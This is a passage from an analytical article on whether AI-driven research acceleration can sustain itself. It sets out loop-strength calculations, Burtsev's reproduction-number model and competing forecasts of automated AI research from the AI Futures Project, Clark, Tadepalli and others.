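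3. With r = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. So 4.5 points of capability have to double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. For the condition to hold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15%.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear uplift. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. That works out to 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points, so the paper concludes that the loop isn't yet strong enough. On these figures, doubling efficiency raises research effort by 48% instead of 100%, and the product in the condition is 0.56.

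Both the reported uplift and the value of r are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues consider an uplift of 4 very likely too high, and an increase in people's output raises total research effort by less. But the threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only the first round of training. They cite another estimate of tenfold a year for all training methods together, which would raise r to 2.1. The strength of the loop in each case is r × 6.5 × ln(uplift) / 16, where 6.5 is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises 2.72-fold:

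| Yearly gain in efficiency | Uplift of 1.6 | Uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (r = 1) | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 10 times (r = 2.1) | 0.40 | 1.18 |

The uplift of 1.6 is Greenblatt's estimate, which Todd trusted more than the staff survey. The loop passes the threshold only with the higher figure for both quantities. The paper's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but it would reverse if the staff were right about their uplift and one of the published estimates the paper cites were also correct.

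Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The table's lowest value, 0.19, implies a factor of about 5. Weighting people's uplift by 0.55 to allow for compute raises the factor to nearly 10. The disagreement between Naam and the paper could be about how much to believe Anthropic's staff.

All these values are averages over more than a year, and the loop has probably become stronger during that time. Cunningham and colleagues published their calculation in September 2026 using a staff survey from April, so it doesn't include METR's November assessment or the uplift of 12 that staff reported in October. That uplift is three times the 4 reported in April. If Anthropic's models gained 7 index points in those six months, the usual pace of the frontier, the loop's strength with r = 1 was about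 1.0. If they gained 14, it was about 0.5. A weight of 0.55 for people would lower these figures to 0.56 and 0.28. Staff polls are too weak as evidence for choosing among these values, but they no longer put the loop clearly below the threshold.

In METR's note, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

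### Loops through money, chips and data

The calculation covers only the loop through research. A company with better models also earns more money, buys more chips and trains still better models. In the version of the model that includes this economic feedback, the strengths of the two loops add up, so the total can exceed 1 even if the research loop alone is below 1. For example, if the revenue loop had a strength of 0.5, adding it to the research loop's 0.56 would give 1.06. Nobody has measured the revenue loop's strength, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

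Cheaper inference creates another loop, because a company can then run more agents on the same chips. This loop appears weak at the moment. When METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, so running more of the same agents would have added little.

Data may limit all of these loops. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may come from better training data. Filtering pretraining text seems to give a one-off gain. Post-training data is more promising because AI can help produce it.

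### Feedback between companies

Research at one company also benefits from what others find out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a reproduction number, which works like the one for an epidemic. If each infected person infects more than one other, the disease spreads. If each improvement in AI's research ability leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, the loop amplifies itself. For a single company, the number is

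reproduction number = χ · a / σ.

Here, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could speed up later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of this potential that survives testing, training and release, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which research gets harder. Suppose a gain in ability could make research 30% faster, half of that speedup survives, and the same gain makes the next improvement 10% harder to find. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 30 / 10 = 1.5. In the standard model, with full automation and no loss in testing, training or release, the reproduction number equals r.

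In Burtsev's basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company's models can therefore improve quickly even if its feedback loop is fading, and a loop that amplifies itself may produce only slow progress at first. So an acceleration of 1.9 can't show by itself that Anthropic's loop has passed the threshold. The delay before a gain speeds up research limits how fast the loop can amplify, however many researchers the company has. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year.

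Two companies' gains can grow if they learn from each other, even if each company's gains would fade alone. Suppose that a gain of 1 at either company leads to a further gain of 0.7 there and 0.4 at the other. Alone, each company's gains would shrink from 1 to 0.7, then 0.49 and 0.34. Together, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, so its gains grow from 1 to 1.1, then 1.21 and 1.33. If each got only 0.2 from its rival, the gains would shrink. They would also eventually shrink if only one company learned from the other, because the learner's gains would not feed back to its rival. For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, which is the factor by which the group's gains eventually grow or shrink each round.

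Improvements can spread through published papers, shared software, staff who change jobs, or access to the same models. Burtsev compares three invented research worlds, each with three groups of researchers. He measures how long the first group takes to cross two capability thresholds, set at 50% and 80% of the way to the limit of current methods:

| World | Research effort | Delay | Years to the lower threshold | Years to the higher threshold |
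|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive companies with strong internal loops | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open exchange, with each group below 1 alone | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Rival blocs with limited exchange | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The open world reaches the higher threshold first, although it puts in the least effort. Burtsev chose the transfer strengths to illustrate the mechanism and set the timescale from expert surveys, so the years are not forecasts. The model also adds a rival's improvement to a company's own as if they never overlapped. In practice, companies often work on the same ideas, and neither gains anything extra from a method both have already found.

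If transfer between companies matters as much as it does in the model, an estimate for one company can miss a feedback loop that runs through several. That would also support McCandlish's safety argument for redacting details of Anthropic's methods, since keeping those details from competitors would weaken the shared loop.

### Measurements that would settle the parameters

Companies hold most of the missing data, and Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like them to publish. Burtsev's model adds the last three rows:

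| Quantity | Measurement that would fix it | What is missing now |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | Training compute of new models, and research spending adjusted for prices, year by year | Reliable compute figures since 2024 and any series on spending |
| Effect of a better model on research | A trial that gives some teams a newer model and others an older one | Studies that compare two models instead of AI with no AI |
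| Weight of AI labour | Share of research spending that goes on running agents | Any public figure |
| Fraction of gains that survive | Share of AI's proposed improvements that reach the next model | Records that follow a proposal from start to finish |
| Delay | Time from an improvement to its use in the company's own research | Dates of first internal use |
| Transfer between companies | How much faster research gets after a rival's method becomes known | Any direct estimate |

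The trial would fill the largest gap, but only if the two models were far enough apart on the index. At the threshold with r = 1, a difference of one index point should raise a team's research output by about 17%. A difference of that size was barely distinguishable from zero in METR's first trial, which had 246 tasks. With models five points apart, output should more than double, which a company could detect with far fewer tasks. The teams would need to have the same number of chips and use their assigned model for months, so that the result reflects finished research and not just faster coding.

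Publishing the share of research spending that goes to agents would be much easier. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the effect of one more index point on research is that share multiplied by the percentage increase in agents that the point is worth. Older estimates put that increase at about 15% to 30%. To reach the 15% threshold, agents would have to account for at least half of research spending at the upper estimate, and more than all of it at the lower one. With r = 2.1, a quarter to a half would be enough. The 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute shows how fast such a share can change, but not how large it is now. The estimates of what a point is worth may also be too low for current models, because they come partly from work published in 2023, before agents could do much research.

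## Forecasting a fast or a gradual loop

Companies keep most of these measurements private, so forecasters extrapolate from the public figures and fill the gaps with judgement. They are trying to predict when AI will be able to do the research and how fast progress will be from then on, two questions that are easy to confuse.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations measure progress in years at the recent pace, which gives us a scale for the second question. We can call the loop gradual if a company never makes more than three years of progress within one year, and fast if it makes ten or more. For a company that has fully automated its research, their estimates imply about a 40% chance of a gradual loop, a 20% chance of a fast one and a 40% chance of something in between. The frontier has recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so ten years of progress would be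 about 150 points, compared with the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

METR estimates that Anthropic made about 1.9 years of progress in the year to October 2026, which is still gradual. If the pace grows steadily from there, doubling about every ten months would bring three years of progress in the following year, and doubling about every three months would bring ten years.

A forecast that AI will take over research in 2027 doesn't settle how fast the loop will run. Even with AI doing all the research, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough.

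### The parts of one forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, publishes the most detailed forecasts of automated research. It became known for its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion occurs late that year (AI Futures Project, *Our first project*).

The *AI 2027* forecasters called 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. These forecasts are consistent because someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a little less may not reach a cumulative 50% until 2029 or 2030. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the forecasters on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that readers treat the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about four in five plausible futures would be slower.

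The AI Futures Project now uses a mathematical model, whose original input was METR's time horizon. The model's first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

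They had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo had also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026, so reaching one working year, or 2,000 hours, would take 11 doublings. By rough extrapolation, that would happen in early 2031 if each doubling took 5.5 months, and in late 2029 if each took four. Requiring three years instead of one would add six months at the four-month rate.

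Even the faster extrapolation gives a date more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. An earlier date requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list disagreement about this as a major weakness of the method. They also doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

In August, they therefore added two other inputs, and they gave the most weight to coding uplift. Their simplest version assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate:

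months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The same formula gives very different dates if we change one estimate at a time to other values that the update discusses:

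| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder | Source of the changed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 | Kokotajlo's estimates |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 | Trend in Anthropic's staff surveys |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 | Anthropic's April staff survey |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 | New developers in METR's second trial |

The other new input is revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index, so a forecaster can guess how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder, then estimate when revenue will reach that level. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips the company uses to serve customers.

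Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the parameters for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Brendan Halstead, the third author, found the model too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

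The August update also forecast slower progress after automation. The forecasting model had left out the time companies need to retrain their AI models with better methods, and including it made a very fast loop less likely.

### What METR's report changed

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the project released a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and their four co-authors (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

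This is a higher bar than automating coding, so we can't compare the date directly with the April medians. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

From METR's report, they estimated that AI was already speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. Adding 80% of METR's increase of 0.9 to the old pace of 1 gives almost the same figure, 1.72. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

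The new figure is also five months ahead of the original scenario. The August estimate was that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The two comparisons use different measures, since the August one combined many indicators and the November one considers only how much AI speeds up AI progress.

They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
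|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain the loop |
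| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's staff polls or on its models' ratings of its own research, so an error at one company could move several forecast dates in the same direction.

The last method also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose the August forecast was right that a real speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance. Suppose also that an investigation like METR's would produce such a figure half the time if the speed-up were real, and one time in ten if it were smaller. The chance that the speed-up is real is then 0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 17%. Discarding every run that doesn't match the estimate treats that chance as 100%. But a surprise this large is also a reason to doubt the model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance. The authors looked for the model's mistake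 but reached no firm conclusion.

Small differences in the estimate greatly change the forecast. Another scenario in the analysis is that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, in which case the gain from AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it keeps growing by the same factor every six months, the following year will bring roughly four years of progress. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, which by the same arithmetic means that AI was speeding up progress 1.24-fold in November. The gain would then have grown only from 0.2 to 0.24, and the following year would bring roughly 1.3 years of progress.

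### Clark's two forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a different event, the arrival of an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. In May 2026, he put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (Clark, *Automating AI Research*, 2026). He also gave a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

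Clark's argument begins with benchmarks of coding, replication and model training, where most scores had risen steeply within two years. He acknowledges that each benchmark has flaws but gives weight to the common trend. From this he concludes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He thinks little of research is more than engineering, because researchers mostly enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and fix it, and ideas like the transformer are rare.

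Clark admitted that AI hadn't yet produced radical new ideas. Ten years after the program AlphaGo surprised experts with a famous move in the game of Go, nothing more impressive had replaced that move as the standard example of machine creativity, and Clark counted this as slight evidence against his own view.

By October, he had changed his mind about the date. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes him as saying he now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. His reasons were mathematical results that looked creative and TasteVal, the test in which models choose and interpret experiments while another agent writes the code.

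TasteVal is weak support for such a specific change. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out that the models didn't have to choose the problem, train a new AI model or decide how to change themselves. The three-month doubling time that impressed Clark also has an interval of 1.7 to 5 months, which means the compute multiplier could grow anywhere from about fivefold to about 130-fold in a year. The mathematical results are more relevant to his earlier doubt because they concern new ideas, but computers can check mathematical proofs.

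Clark made his October forecast before METR's report. The September paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, which Clark co-wrote with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, is more tentative about dates. It mentions extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Not everyone who accepts METR's findings shares the AI Futures Project's dates. Zvi, who blogs at thezvi, agrees with the shift towards earlier dates but worries that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI expect them to be a few years away rather than a few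 months.

### The case for a gradual loop

The most direct reply to the November forecast is *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), by an economist who had at first supported METR's findings. Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that AI caused most of the speedup.

He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. By his calculation, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold without any change in uplift. He thinks such an increase is very likely, since a company whose researchers can test more ideas would want to give them more chips. If it happened, AI accounts for less of the acceleration. But Anthropic may have bought some of those chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, in which case that part of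 the gain would still depend on AI.

Tadepalli also tests large uplift claims by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. He considers an uplift of 7 and uses Ryan Greenblatt's model of how researchers and compute combine. Losing chips would cancel an uplift of 7 when

7^0.55 × (share of chips left)^0.45 = 1,

which leaves 9% of the chips. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its frontier models. If duplicated effort means that four times as many people get only twice as much done, it should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's staff would reject both trades.

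OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same model, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3. This understates the total benefit of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. But GPT-5.2 is from late 2025, about when Anthropic's acceleration began, so the comparison is a fair guide to how much newer models have added. It is the best evidence against a large recent uplift, although it comes from a different company.

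Tadepalli's evidence from Google DeepMind is less convincing. The company's new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public benchmarks, although many people had assumed that those two companies would use better internal models to pull further ahead. That suggests better internal models don't yet give a company a decisive advantage. However, a company can also catch up by learning from its rivals, and Tadepalli concedes that a gap probably remains between the companies' unreleased models.

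Naam argued in September that the feedback loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He responded to the new evidence in November by citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. Naam also thinks it was irresponsible of Anthropic to redact METR's best evidence.

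Naam's main argument is the 33-fold gap between benchmark extrapolations and the length of task that agents reliably finish at OpenAI. That gap alone wouldn't rule out a fast loop, because it amounts to five doublings, or 20 months at METR's pace, and Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon closes such gaps. His stronger point is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than the benchmarks, so the gap is widening. If this continues, the projected date of a fast loop will get later every month. But agents' success rates on OpenAI's longer tasks have risen quickly.

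Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence dates from July, when agents failed at open research questions in shadow evaluations that the two helped run. METR's report doesn't refute that evidence, since Anthropic's staff said AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. Assistance could have doubled the pace of research even though agents still couldn't finish a good paper alone. But the shadow evaluations are more relevant to whether AI can replace researchers than to how fast people and AI will progress together in the meantime.

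The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term "lossy self-improvement" for a loop that works without running away. Burtsev's reproduction number shows how losses can have this effect. Suppose each gain in AI's research ability would lead to 1.5 further gains of the same size if nothing were lost, but testing, retraining, safety checks and release each preserve only 80% of the benefit. Only 41% of the benefit remains after all four steps, so the reproduction number falls from 1.5 to 0.61 and the loop fades.

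Forecasters outside the field's inner circle generally expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The expert panel answered in April and May, long before METR's report. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since AI has to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 median is therefore more comparable to the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028, where the two groups disagree by decades, than to the project's date for a superhuman AI researcher.

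### Premises behind the disagreement

Much of the argument about time horizons concerns how reliable agents have to be. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if a program can easily check its work. If its attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed 88% of the time. If only a researcher can tell success from failure, every failed attempt takes up her time, and the 80% horizon that Naam uses, or the stricter standard Marcus wants, is a better guide. Forecasts based on benchmarks therefore depend on the assumption that either most valuable research is easy to check or agents will become reliable without such checks.

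Clark disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about the same assumption, which is how much of research is routine engineering. If most of it is, agents can advance the frontier even with mediocre judgement. If progress depends on a few good decisions about what to study, human researchers will remain the bottleneck however fast agents write code. Some agents beat human researchers on Anthropic's scored problem, and others failed in the shadow evaluations. These results fit either view, because nobody knows which kind of problem contributes more to frontier progress.

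The AI Futures Project also assumes in its model that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is one more research problem. Tadepalli replies that other fields may need data that AI researchers can't generate, such as the results of slow physical experiments. He considers this bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question. METR studied only AI research at one company, so its report gives people who already doubted the project's assumption no reason to change their minds.

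### Forecasts that missed in both directions

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The period isn't quite over, but the forecast looks too early, because METR found in the autumn of 2026 that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

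In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that agents might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. For 2026, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi. This time his expectation was too low, if METR's central estimate is right.

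The AI Futures Project also changed direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, its December 2025 update, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A major reason was that the project now expected AI to speed up research less before automation was complete. If METR is right, the speedup eleven months later was much higher than the project had expected. The project's dates have moved by years in response to a few months of data, so a forecast for any particular quarter of 2027 deserves little confidence.

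### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's forecasts describe how soon AI could reach each milestone if companies went as fast as they technically can. The project clarified this in August because some of its forecasters had left open whether they were allowing for government intervention. That condition already looks doubtful, since OpenAI paused some training in 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which sets out what he thinks AI legislation should contain.

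If companies pause training for six months in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher arrives that year, that outcome alone won't show whether the forecast or the gradualists were right. We would also need to know how much work the pause prevented. Researchers can keep using existing models while a company suspends training, so the pause may delay progress by much less than six months. A pause at one company may hardly delay the frontier if its rivals continue.
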